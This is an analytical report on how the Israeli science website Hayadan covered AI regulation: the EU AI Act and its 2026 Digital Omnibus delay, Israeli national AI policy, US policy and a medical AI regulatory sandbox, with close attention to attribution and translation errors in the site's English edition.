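# Hayadan's coverage of AI regulation, the EU AI Act and Israeli AI policy

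## What is Hayadan, and how do articles on AI law reach it?

Hayadan (הידען, roughly "the erudite person") is an Israeli popular science website in Hebrew. The journalist Avi Blizovsky founded it in 1997 and still edits it. Its main subjects are space, the environment, medicine, computing and history, and its archive holds more than 25,000 articles, according to its "about" page. Since 2023 it has published articles on AI regulation, including Israeli government policy and the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. More recent articles cover medical AI and the effect of AI on democracy.

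Hayadan serves the general Hebrew-reading public. Blizovsky and Inbar (2015), in *Advocating science and space*, a paper for an astronautics congress, reported 350,000 to 400,000 page views a month from about 150,000 people. They also wrote that many Hebrew Wikipedia articles rely on Hayadan as a credible source. The figures are the founder's own and are eleven years old. The archive then held 17,500 articles and has since grown by roughly two a day. AI law makes up a very small part of the total.

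Blizovsky has worked as a journalist since 1983. He covered the environment for a Haifa newspaper in the 1980s, then technology and science for the business section of the daily *Haaretz* from 1994 to 2000, and then spent twenty years at the media group People and Computers. Since 1999 he has also edited Chiportal, a site about the chip industry. He earned a degree in economics and management from the Technion in 1993. His background is in technology reporting, and none of the writers the "about" page lists as prominent specializes in law. Their fields are environment, chemistry, history, futurism and space. The page lists three permanent staff members, and Blizovsky is the only journalist among them. This probably explains why so much of the material on AI law came from outside.

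According to the same page, the site bases its content on peer-reviewed scientific articles. This may be true of its astronomy coverage, but it is not true of its policy coverage. A parliamentary briefing or an academic's commentary on a vote is not peer-reviewed, and a reader who wants to check it has to go to the law or document behind it.

Some regulatory terms recur in these articles. Horizontal legislation is one law that covers AI in all sectors, as in the EU. Under sectoral regulation, Israel's chosen approach, each field's regulator, such as the health or finance authorities, makes its own rules. Soft regulation relies on non-binding tools such as ethical principles, guidance and voluntary standards. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company or hospital tests a new product under temporary or relaxed rules.

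### Three routes to publication

Some articles are translations of work by outside academics. In June 2023 Hayadan published a piece on the EU's draft law by Nello Cristianini, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath. He had written it in English for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. Hayadan kept his name and post at the top, but its English version, *The European Union has approved a draft law to regulate artificial intelligence*, misspells his name as "Christianini" and names no translator. The English page ends with a pointer to TheMarker, the business newspaper that grew out of Blizovsky's old section at *Haaretz*, so the Hebrew text may have come from there. The opinions in the article are Cristianini's, and Hayadan selected it for Israeli readers.

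Hayadan also draws on official documents. The Knesset Research and Information Center, the research service of Israel's parliament, prepared a briefing on generative AI for the Knesset's science and technology committee in June 2023. Roy Goldschmidt wrote it and Yuval Wurgan approved it. A month later, Hayadan reproduced Goldschmidt (2023) in two parts under the title *בינה מלאכותית יוצרת* ("Generative Artificial Intelligence").

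The reproduction is close but incomplete. Hayadan added at least one heading and some pictures, several of which were made with the image generator DALL-E 2 from ideas that the captions credit to Blizovsky. The footnotes are missing, although a few of their numbers remain in the text. The English edition also lacks two explanatory passages, one on hallucinations (the false or meaningless output that AI systems sometimes produce) and one on the alignment problem (the difficulty of making such systems act in line with human norms and values). It is unclear whether Hayadan omitted these passages on purpose. A reader commenting on the first part thanked the site and asked for a link to the document.

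In November 2024, Hayadan handled a second official text more freely, condensing an audit of Israel's preparedness in AI by the State Comptroller, the country's public auditor. *The state auditor* (2024) largely follows the official summary and opens with a list of key figures. Its criticisms of the government are therefore the Comptroller's, even where the article has no quotation marks.

Blizovsky also reports on AI policy himself. In July 2026 he covered the launch of a regulatory sandbox for medical AI, with trials in three hospitals (Blizovsky (2026), in *האם אלגוריתם יכול להחליט בלי רופא*, "Can an algorithm decide without a doctor?"). In September he covered the dispute over the pace of AI development (Blizovsky (2026), in *האם צריך להאט את מרוץ הבינה המלאכותית*, "Should the AI race be slowed?").

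Articles that Blizovsky writes himself can still contain other people's arguments. His October article on AI and democracy (Blizovsky, 2026) starts from a new book by the Harvard historian Jill Lepore and an interview with her in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. He sets out her argument, adds reservations that are clearly his own, and lists his sources at the end. He also writes that AI can help an independent journalist find sources and read studies, but that the journalist must remain responsible for verifying the facts and publishing the conclusions.

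### Whose name is on the article

Hayadan's listing pages do not distinguish between these routes. Its *Intellectual Property* topic page lists both halves of the Knesset paper under Avi Blizovsky's name, dated 6 and 7 July 2023, so someone who read only that page would take him for the author. The first part, *A document of the Knesset Research Center*, has a credit line naming Goldschmidt as the writer. The second part, *Artificial intelligence*, refers only to the Knesset's research division and links back to the first part, so a reader who arrives there from a search engine may never see Goldschmidt's name.

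The name on a listing seems to record who posted or supplied an item. Older entries on the same topic page have "Scientific American Israel" and "The science service" where Blizovsky's name appears, and neither is a person. Hayadan also has a tag page for Wurgan, who approved the paper, and both parts appear on it.

An editor usually writes the standfirst, the summary between a headline and the article, so it needs to be treated separately. The standfirst to the second Knesset part attributes to the Knesset's researchers the view that all attempts to regulate AI were "at best amateurish", but the word "amateurish" does not appear in the article itself. Quoting it as Goldschmidt's would attribute an editor's phrase to a parliamentary researcher, and quoting the body of the article as Blizovsky's would attribute a researcher's words to an editor.

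The table names the author of the text where the evidence allows. Hayadan's unsigned article on the European Parliament's final vote can be dated only from its opening words, "Last week", and the date of the vote, 13 March 2024. The piece on the Comptroller dates the report's publication to "yesterday", and the State Comptroller of Israel's *The State Comptroller Published a Report on AI and Cyber* (2024) is dated 12 November.

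| Date | Author | Origin | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Cristianini | Translation of an article in The Conversation | The EU's draft law on AI |
| 6 July 2023 | Goldschmidt | Knesset research paper, part one | Generative AI and the policy issues it raises |
| 7 July 2023 | Goldschmidt | Knesset research paper, part two | AI policy in Israel, the EU and the United States |
| March 2024 | Not identified | Not identified | The European Parliament's approval of the EU AI Act |
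| 13 November 2024 | Not identified | Condensed from the State Comptroller's audit | Israel's national preparedness in AI |
| 12 July 2026 | Blizovsky | Own report | A regulatory sandbox for medical AI |
| 16 September 2026 | Blizovsky | Own report | Whether to slow the AI race |
| 12 October 2026 | Blizovsky | Own article, on Lepore's book | AI and democracy |

The list is probably incomplete, since Blizovsky's October article links to another Hayadan piece, whose headline translates as "The fear is not of AI but of who will control it". Every entry with Blizovsky as its identified author is from 2026. For 2023 and 2024, his views and any editorial line can be inferred only from which articles the site selected and from the headlines and standfirsts.

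Anyone searching the Hebrew archive will need several words for the same concept. Goldschmidt calls generative AI *yotzeret* ("creating"), while Blizovsky in 2026 uses the borrowed word *generativit*. A regulatory sandbox is a "sand box" (*kufsat hol*) in the Knesset paper and a "sand crate" (*argaz hol*) in the report on medical AI. Regulation can be either the native word *asdara* or the borrowed *regulatzia*. A heading in the English version of the article on the Comptroller reads "Regulation (regulation)", presumably because the Hebrew heading had both words.

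### The limits of the English edition

Hayadan has offered its contents in English and Arabic since 2024. Another copy of the "about" page described the English version as automated translation with corrections. Some errors remained on that page, which listed Hayadan as active "since XNUMX" with "over XNUMX articles". XNUMX looks like a placeholder that the translation software left where a number belonged.

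This matters little on an "about" page, but it destroys the information in an article about public spending. Goldschmidt reports that, according to Ziv Katzir, who directed the national AI programme, total investment in the programme was a billion shekels in two instalments, counting the 2023 and 2024 budgets. In the English edition, the sum first appears as "NIS 2024 billion" and later as "NIS XNUMX billion", followed by the stray word "beats". Goldschmidt's Hebrew has "billion shekels" with no numeral, and the software seems to have filled the gap with a year from the brackets that follow. The Hebrew word for instalments, *pe'imot*, also means beats or pulses, which explains both "beats" and the budget's "first pulse" in the article on the Comptroller.

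The English version gives other sums in the same article correctly, including the 10 billion shekels over five years that an earlier expert group had recommended and the 5.2 billion that a later committee proposed. Someone reading only the English can see that "NIS 2024 billion" is wrong, but cannot tell which of the plausible figures are right.

The English edition also calls generative AI "creative artificial intelligence" almost throughout the Knesset paper. This is a literal translation of *yotzeret*, and it wrongly suggests that Goldschmidt is making a claim about machine creativity. The usual term appears once in the first part, where Goldschmidt had put the English word "Generative" in brackets after the Hebrew one. The translation of Cristianini's article uses "generative", so a search of the English site for either word alone will miss some of the coverage.

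Hebrew print leaves out most vowels and attaches words like "the" and "to" to the front of the next word, so the same letters can have several readings. For example, "the regulation" and "installation" look identical. Cristianini's article was translated from English into Hebrew and back, and this ambiguity is presumably why Hayadan's English version says that the president of the European Commission first proposed "This installation" in the summer of 2019. The change from "shaping global standards" to "designing" them is harmless, but Hayadan's version also omits a clause that qualified his statement that the law would cover almost all sectors of society. Since his English original exists, there is no reason to quote him from Hayadan.

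Some errors change who did or said what. The article on the Comptroller refers to an agreement between the innovation minister and "the head of the National Assembly", a body Israel does not have. This is almost certainly the National Security Council, which appears near the top of the article as the "National Security Headquarters". The software apparently failed to recognise its Hebrew abbreviation. The recommendations for the national programme in the Knesset paper include a national supercomputing centre, which the English version calls a "supranational calculation center", implying that several countries would share it.

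In the most serious case, the English edition drops an attribution. Goldschmidt writes that, *according to* people who took part in planning an earlier and larger initiative, the limited scope of the programme that Israel adopted harms its chances of leading in AI. The English edition has "To the dismay of those who took part in the planning", and then states the harm as a fact. This presents a complaint from people whose own plan was not adopted as a finding of the parliament's research service, and nothing in the English sentence would prompt a reader to check the Hebrew. The Hebrew page is the more reliable source for any quotation or figure from Hayadan on AI policy, and for the Knesset paper, Goldschmidt's own document is better still.

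## What did Hayadan tell its readers about the EU AI Act?

Hayadan published three accounts of the EU AI Act before it became law: Cristianini's article, Goldschmidt's summary in the Knesset paper, and the unsigned article on the European Parliament's final vote. The first two, from 2023, describe a draft. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and the Parliament adopted its own version on 14 June 2023. The Parliament then had to negotiate a single text with the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the negotiators changed several of the rules described in the 2023 accounts.

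### The four risk categories

Cristianini explained that the law regulates particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and sorts them into four risk categories: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The negotiators kept this structure, so his outline is still a fair introduction to the Act.

He gave predictive policing and live face recognition on street cameras as examples of the unacceptable risks that the law bans. In predictive policing, software uses personal information to estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime. The final ban on predictive policing is narrower than his description suggests, because it applies only to estimates based solely on profiling or personality traits.

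High-risk uses are legal but come with obligations, including disclosure, registration in a special database, and monitoring or auditing. Cristianini gave the example of software that makes mortgage decisions. He wrote that people in the EU should be able to trust that such software has passed careful checks for discrimination by sex or ethnic background. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use.

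Limited-risk systems must meet only minimal transparency requirements. Companies that run bots producing text or images must tell users they are dealing with a machine. Cristianini gave no example of minimal risk, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* mentions video games and spam filters, which the law does not regulate.

Hayadan's version conveys the categories accurately, apart from some clumsy wording in the English edition, such as "invalid risks" for unacceptable ones. A bigger problem is that Hayadan omits the clause "although defence will be exempt", which follows "almost all sectors of society" in the original article for The Conversation. The Act as adopted does exempt AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Israel has a large defence industry, so the exemption would have interested Hayadan's readers more than most other readers.

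### What changed after the draft

Goldschmidt's summary, in the second of the two parts Hayadan published, is more detailed than Cristianini's article. He drew on a European Parliament publication, so he described the Parliament's version of the Act, which was stricter in places than the final law.

One example is recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social networks. The draft classed these as high-risk on networks with at least 45 million users, a threshold from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The final text dropped this category. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, the assessment of AI built into very large platforms starts with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the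 AI Act afterwards. AI systems meant to influence how people vote, which Goldschmidt also listed, remain high-risk.

The rules for foundation models, the large models that companies build other products on, changed more. The draft required their providers to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, to assess and reduce risks, and to register the models in a European database. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models and covers them in a separate chapter. Most providers face limited requirements, such as transparency, and only those whose models pose "systemic risks" face stricter ones. The broad duty to reduce risks therefore applies to far fewer companies than Goldschmidt's readers would have expected.

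The draft also required providers of generative models such as GPT to disclose that AI had created the content, design the model so that it would not generate illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. Hayadan's English edition reverses the last requirement, describing a model that "does not publish summaries". The final Act kept a duty to publish a summary of the training content, so anyone relying on the English page would get a current legal obligation backwards.

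Goldschmidt also reported that the draft excluded research and open-source AI components. The exemption for systems developed solely for scientific research survived. The open-source exemption is only partial, since an open licence does not exempt a high-risk system or permit a banned use. A company that supplies part of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access needed to comply. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from this requirement, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

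The negotiators also weakened the ban on emotion recognition. The draft prohibited it in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and educational institutions. The final ban covers only workplaces and education, and the Commission lists other uses of emotion recognition as high-risk.

### The article on the final vote

The European Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to The Next Web's *EU finally adopts AI Act, marking a ‘new era’ for artificial intelligence* (2024). The article in Hayadan describes bans on uses such as behavioural manipulation and social scoring, and "considerable obligations" for high-risk uses in health, critical infrastructure, border control, education and law. It also presents the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, as a precedent for European rules with worldwide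 effects.

Most of this comes from Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI Act could have global impact* (2024), a comment that the British think tank published on the day of the vote. The summaries under the two headlines are almost identical. Both articles give the same examples of bans and high-risk uses in the same order, and both include the observation that Meta and Microsoft updated their services within two years of the GDPR. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, but Hayadan's article does not mention Chatham House. It is not known who adapted the comment.

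The adapter added a few things, including a quotation from Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market. In Hayadan's English edition, Breton calls Europe "the global standard-setter" in the reliability of AI. *EU AI Act Approved by European Parliament*, by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes him as saying "a global standard-setter in trustworthy AI", a more modest claim. Hebrew has no indefinite article, so the difference may have arisen in translation.

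Hayadan also wrongly added that the EU was formulating a series of policies that included the Act and a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation that includes many countries outside the EU, drew up that treaty. (It is also distinct from the Council of the EU, with which it is often confused.) The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU joined it like any other party, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026.

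The mistake obscured Israel's involvement in the treaty. Israel is not in the EU and has no vote on its laws, but it signed this treaty on the first day, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The database shows no Israeli ratification. By 15 June 2026, when Albania signed, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories.

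### Biometric identification

All three accounts cover biometric identification, but they disagree. Cristianini wrote that the Parliament would allow live face recognition only after a crime and with judicial authorisation. Goldschmidt's list shows that this merged two rules. The draft banned all live identification in public places. The exception for serious crimes, with judicial approval, applied to identifying people afterwards, for example from recorded footage. The March 2024 article gives "biometric identification" as an example of a banned use, as does Chatham House.

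The Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with limited exceptions, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The Council of the EU treats the identification of people involved in criminal investigations as high-risk, which means it is allowed, subject to strict requirements. Neither rule covers unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone only checks whether the user is the owner.

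Goldschmidt's account of the draft is therefore the most precise of the three, but the final law is more permissive than the draft he described. The 2024 article is the least accurate, even though the final law was available when it was written. In fairness, the Council of the EU's own diagram puts "facial recognition" under unacceptable risk without qualification.

### The timetable

Cristianini expected the EU to pass the law by about the end of 2023 and its rules to take effect two or three years later. The first estimate was close. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, but the Council did not formally adopt the law until 21 May 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

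EU laws often enter into force well before anyone has to comply with them. Cristianini's English text distinguishes the two stages, but Hayadan's English edition uses "enter into force" for both, so the law seems to enter into force at the end of 2023 and again two or three years later.

The second estimate was right for some rules and too early for others. The Act applies in stages, and in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the largest stage through Regulation 2026/1744, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

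| Rules | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency, including for chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers of AI generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
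| High-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the law, so without them it has to work out for itself what the law requires. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Member states were also late setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

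The Omnibus loosened a rule that was already in force. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to *ensure* that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, concludes that "nothing already in force was rolled back", which is not quite right.

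The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and merely buy time. The criticism of the amendments is largely fair for the high-risk rules, since the core obligations are the same and only start later. It is less fair to the amendments as a whole, which include a new ban and move machinery onto a list of products that the Act mostly leaves to their own sector's laws. The Act is known for its horizontal approach, but this move makes it rely slightly more on sectoral regulation.

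As of early December 2026, the Act's bans, rules for general-purpose models and transparency rules apply, but its high-risk obligations do not. So mortgage applicants in the EU will have to wait another year for the protection under the Act that Cristianini described in 2023.

### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through global companies that adopt them everywhere. Hayadan's March 2024 article says "the big question" is whether this will happen with AI, but doesn't answer it. The article also repeats Chatham House's remark that the GDPR's effect on privacy is disputed.

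However, Hayadan left out most of the reasons to doubt the Act's global influence. Chatham House had written that global influence was "by no means guaranteed". China was already exporting its own standards along with its technology, and Britain and the United States had put growth and innovation first. These omissions left Hayadan's readers with only the GDPR as evidence, which suggests a Brussels effect.

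The evidence since then is mixed. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, which found that nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But foreign companies that sell in Europe have to follow the Act there anyway, so mentioning it does not show that they apply the same rules elsewhere.

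There is less sign of governments copying the law. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds few imitators and names Canada and Brazil as the closest. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* adds Colorado, whose AI law American lawyers have described as influenced by the EU's approach. It also notes that China has largely taken its own approach and that South Korea and Japan have focused on innovation. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions try out different rules and learn from one another. On this evidence, a strong Brussels effect has not appeared so far, though most of the high-risk rules that companies might adopt worldwide do not yet apply even in Europe.

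Israeli companies can come under the Act without any Brussels effect. Givoni points out in the business newspaper *Calcalist* that a European company with a development centre in Tel Aviv has to meet the Act's transparency rules if it uses the centre's code and models in its European products. Both of Hayadan's articles on the Act mention that it covers any business operating in the EU, but neither discusses what this means for Israeli firms.

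## What did it report about policy in Israel, the United States and the international summits?

Hayadan's fullest account of AI policy in Israel and the United States is Goldschmidt's Knesset research paper, which describes policy as of early June 2023. The paper summarises what other people had decided, proposed or criticised. It makes no policy recommendations of its own, although Hayadan introduced the second part as more of the research division's "recommendations".

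### The policy questions in part one

In part one, Goldschmidt explained why AI had become a political subject. Generative AI had spread quickly, many technology leaders and scientists had called for a six-month freeze on new development, and a separate public statement had warned of severe risks. Goldschmidt then set out concerns about employment, disinformation, discrimination and intellectual property.

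On employment, he cited a March 2023 draft study of the American labour market, which found that highly paid occupations were more exposed to language models than poorly paid ones. By its estimate, the models would affect about half the tasks in 19% of jobs and about a tenth of the tasks in 80%. He contrasted this with a World Economic Forum survey. According to his summary, new jobs would outnumber lost ones by 2027, and the total would grow by more than 25%, and by about 11% among Israeli companies.

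Hayadan repeated without comment the figure of a 25% rise in jobs within five years, which is almost certainly a misreading. Such a rise would be extraordinary, and the Forum forecast a net loss of 14 million jobs. The 25% was probably the gap between the share of companies that expected AI to add jobs and the share that expected it to remove them.

Goldschmidt warned that the usual remedies for disinformation, such as fact-checking and teaching people to be more critical, might not work against material made with AI. He expected discrimination to spread as AI systems gained more power to make decisions, particularly without human involvement. He took his questions about intellectual property from the US Congressional Research Service, including who, if anyone, owns the copyright in AI output and whether training a model on protected works is infringement or fair use. He did not answer them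 or discuss how Israeli copyright law would apply.

### Israel's national programme

The paper's discussion of Israel is mostly about investment. In August 2021, Government Resolution 212 made the minister of innovation, science and technology responsible for AI policy, including regulation, data, ethics and the use of AI in civilian public services. A team from several ministries, led by the innovation ministry's director-general, was to make recommendations.

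The resolution also called for approval of a plan from Telem, a forum of public bodies concerned with national research infrastructure. The plan included training researchers, building a supercomputing centre, improving language processing in Hebrew and Arabic, and creating a regulatory environment in which these fields could develop. The English edition spells the forum's name "TLM", "Telam" and "Talm", so a reader could mistake it for several organisations.

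Two expert groups had already proposed programmes. The National Initiative for Secure Intelligent Systems began work in 2018 and, in its 2020 report, recommended a budget of NIS 10 billion over five years and a dedicated administration in the Prime Minister's Office. In December 2020, a committee appointed by Telem asked for about NIS 5.2 billion and wanted existing bodies to run the programme.

The government chose a much smaller national programme, based on the Telem committee's work. It announced the programme in July 2022 and approved it in February 2023 through Resolution 173, "Strengthening Israel's technological leadership". The programme was meant to speed up research, help industry with infrastructure and bring AI into the civilian public sector. The Finance Ministry would commit up to NIS 500 million, and Telem's members would contribute from their own budgets between 2023 and 2026.

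Goldschmidt could not find the full plan and wrote that its total budget was unclear. A footnote in the original attributes the NIS 1 billion total, which the English edition garbles, to an email that Ziv Katzir, the programme's director, sent to the Knesset's researchers on 1 June 2023. Hayadan left out the footnotes, so its readers could not tell that the figure came from a private reply rather than a budget document.

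A billion shekels is about a fifth of what the Telem committee wanted and a tenth of the earlier proposal, though the comparison is rough because Katzir counted only the budgets approved by then. The gap helps explain why people who had planned the larger initiative were disappointed. They wanted Israel to repeat its success in cybersecurity, which they attributed to spotting the field early and concentrating effort on it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also compared AI to cybersecurity on 5 June 2023, two days before the date on the paper. He promised to convene teams to discuss civilian and military AI policy, aiming to make Israel a power in AI as it was in cyber.

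Goldschmidt cautioned that he had not reviewed what the government was doing in practice, but he gave some examples:

- about NIS 5.5 million for Hebrew and Arabic datasets on which developers could build language models;
- a call for proposals for a research laboratory in supercomputing and AI;
- another call for software that would help explain AI decisions, preserve privacy and support distributed learning, in which a model learns from data held in different places;
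- a team from several ministries to examine AI in finance;
- an agreement between the Knesset and the Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds technology companies, to use the Knesset's databases for language processing.

The English edition mixes up the two calls for proposals. It assigns the laboratory to privacy and distributed learning, and the software to supercomputing.

### The draft policy of October 2022

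The innovation ministry published a draft policy on AI regulation and ethics for public comment in October 2022. The draft rejected horizontal legislation on AI "at this time", but left open a change as the field developed and its implications became clearer. It instead offered ethical principles, under which AI should serve growth and Israeli leadership in innovation, respect fundamental rights, and avoid unlawful discrimination. Systems should also be transparent, explainable, reliable and secure, and the people responsible for them should be accountable.

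The English edition translates the last principle as "liability". This is misleading in a document about soft regulation, because liability normally means a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Goldschmidt's word, *ahrayutiyut*, means accountability.

The Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, raised three objections in a position paper that Goldschmidt summarised. It argued that relying only on soft regulation and ethics did not match developments abroad and would open an unnecessary gap between Israel and other developed countries. This argument is less persuasive now, since few governments have copied the EU AI Act and the EU has postponed much of it.

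The institute also objected that the draft dealt with the private market and ignored the government's own use of AI. This criticism is stronger, because people who dislike how the tax authority uses AI cannot switch to another one, as they often can with a bank or shop. It became stronger still four months after the draft appeared, when the government approved Resolution 173, a programme to increase the use of AI in the public sector.

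Finally, the institute objected that the government could not sensibly regulate AI while neglecting related fields such as privacy and cybersecurity, where the institute thought regulation had failed. Many AI systems process personal data, so weak privacy rules would affect people even if the AI policy were good. Goldschmidt reported these criticisms without saying whether he agreed and included no reply from the ministry.

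The innovation and justice ministries published the final policy in December 2023. It kept the draft's central choice to regulate AI by sector, with soft tools where possible, rather than through a single law. It is unclear whether Hayadan covered the final version. Its next known article on national policy, from November 2024, was about the State Comptroller's audit.

### The United States

Goldschmidt wrote that the United States had no regulatory framework comparable to the one emerging in the EU, and suggested that the two might differ on AI much as they do on privacy. He began with President Trump's executive order of February 2019 on maintaining American leadership in AI. The order set five goals:

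- achieving technological breakthroughs in government, industry and universities;
- developing standards and removing barriers to testing and using AI;
- training workers;
- building public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy;
- promoting an international environment that supports American research.

In a memorandum that followed in November 2020, the White House budget office told federal agencies to avoid rules that would endanger innovation and a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. Agencies could still regulate AI in their own fields, according to the level of risk. Goldschmidt took this reading from a review by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In leaving regulation to individual agencies, American policy was closer to Israel's 2022 draft than to the EU's single law. The budget office also required agencies to plan how they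 would regulate AI, but only a few of the 41 relevant agencies had done so by the time Goldschmidt wrote.

In October 2022, the Biden White House published its "AI bill of rights", which called for safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated systems. According to the Brookings review, the government was now focusing on risks to people's rights and to the economy, whereas earlier programmes had focused on opportunities.

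Goldschmidt confusingly calls the document a *hatza'at hok*, a bill before parliament, whereas "bill of rights" in English means a list of rights. He does make clear that it was only a recommendation and that agencies applied it to different degrees. Hayadan put the passage under the heading "The White House intervenes", which is a strong description of non-binding advice, and the White House had already issued an executive order on AI more than three years earlier. The English edition also mistranslates the comparison with earlier programmes, saying they focused on "company opportunities". The Hebrew word *hevra* means both "company" and "society", and Goldschmidt meant society.

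The most detailed proposals in Hayadan's US coverage came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman called regulation essential and said companies should have to test powerful models internally and externally before releasing them. He asked the government to consider licensing or registering models above a certain level of capability, with incentives for companies that met the safety requirements. Because the technology was changing quickly, he wanted a flexible system in which all interested parties would keep updating the standards. He also suggested looking at how licensing could work globally, possibly with an intergovernmental organisation to set standards and supervise.

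These were the views of a businessman whose own company would have needed a licence. Licensing could have made OpenAI safer but also made it harder for competitors to enter the market. Goldschmidt did not discuss this. The only other congressional hearing he described was about federal agencies' own use of AI and the training their employees would need.

### The sandbox for medical AI

In Goldschmidt's paper, regulatory sandboxes appear only as part of the EU's draft law. Three years later, on 12 July 2026, Hayadan published Blizovsky's article on an Israeli sandbox, a programme of the Health Ministry and the Innovation Authority for highly autonomous medical AI. The article opens with questions about who is responsible when a system decides that no doctor needs to see a scan, and whether an algorithm may suggest changes to a patient's medication.

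The Israel Innovation Authority's call for proposals, *Regulatory Sandbox for Breakthrough AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2026), was open from 7 January to 14 April. It offered funding and guidance from regulators to companies with technologies that went "beyond decision support". The authority announced the results on 9 July in *Three Israeli HealthTech Companies Selected to Advance Autonomous AI Systems* (2026). Each company runs its own pilot at a hospital, with guidance from the ministry and the authority.

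| Company | Hospital | What the system does | What would change for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsenmore | Beilinson | Analyses ultrasound scans that pregnant women perform at home | They would no longer have to interpret every routine scan |
| Cordio Medical | The heart failure clinic at Ichilov, in Tel Aviv | Looks for signs of deterioration in patients at home and recommends changes to medication | They would set the treatment protocol in advance, and the system would work within it |
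| Simahook | Hadassah's Ein Kerem and Mount Scopus centres | Guides staff in real time as they estimate a fetus's weight by ultrasound | Staff who are not ultrasound specialists could perform the scan |

Cordio's system combines recordings of the patient's voice with questionnaires, data from a smartphone and smartwatch, and medical records. The pilot will also examine how to regulate AI that carries out treatment. *Israel Launches Regulatory Sandbox to Test Autonomous Medical AI Systems* (Russ, 2026), a news agency report, describes the same three pilots but spells two of the companies' names "Plesanmore" and "Simhawk".

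The official announcement confirms Blizovsky's account of the hospitals and the purpose of each trial. The three pilots test quite different degrees of autonomy. The question in his headline, whether an algorithm can decide without a doctor, best fits Pulsenmore's pilot, which is meant to establish a regulatory pathway for a system that makes clinical decisions by itself. Cordio's system makes recommendations within limits set by a doctor, and Simahook's helps a person carry out an examination.

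Blizovsky's summary says that the main test is whether an algorithm can detect when it lacks enough information and must pass the decision to a doctor. In its announcement, the Israel Innovation Authority sets no such rule and gives no threshold for any of the three systems. The caption under Blizovsky's photograph of the Pulsenmore device is more exact, saying that the pilot will examine whether AI can analyse routine scans and determine when a doctor also needs to interpret them. The system will save doctors little time if it refers too many scans, and it may miss a problem with a pregnancy if it refers too few.

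Recognising when it lacks information would also not be enough to make such a system safe. A blurred scan is a fairly obvious reason to ask a doctor, but a system can also confidently misread a clear one. Blizovsky's standfirst lists missed findings as a separate issue, along with responsibility, human oversight and updates to a system after it enters use. The English summary on Hayadan's *Medical Artificial Intelligence* topic page omits much of this. Its test is whether the algorithm "knows when it is not", presumably meaning not right, and that sentence does not mention a doctor.

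The government calls the programme the first of its kind in Israel. That can only mean the first for this sort of medical AI, because Cahane and Sierra (2025), in *Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel*, had already studied Israeli AI sandboxes, including some in operation. The announcement is also partly promotional. Officials speak of global leadership and faster access to international markets, and the agency helping to oversee the trials is also funding the companies.

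As of July 2026, Israel, like most countries, had no comprehensive regulatory framework for autonomous medical AI, according to the Israel Innovation Authority. The sandbox is meant to provide the experience needed to write one, without waiting for new legislation. The sandbox is an example of sectoral regulation, and it goes further than the 2022 ethical principles because the Health Ministry intends the pilots to lead to a way of approving products.

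### Later American orders and the summits

Searches in Hebrew and English found no Hayadan articles on the American executive orders on AI since October 2023 or on the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and reached New Delhi in 2026. Some coverage may exist, because the searches did not cover every summit by name and Hayadan's varied Hebrew terms make articles easy to miss.

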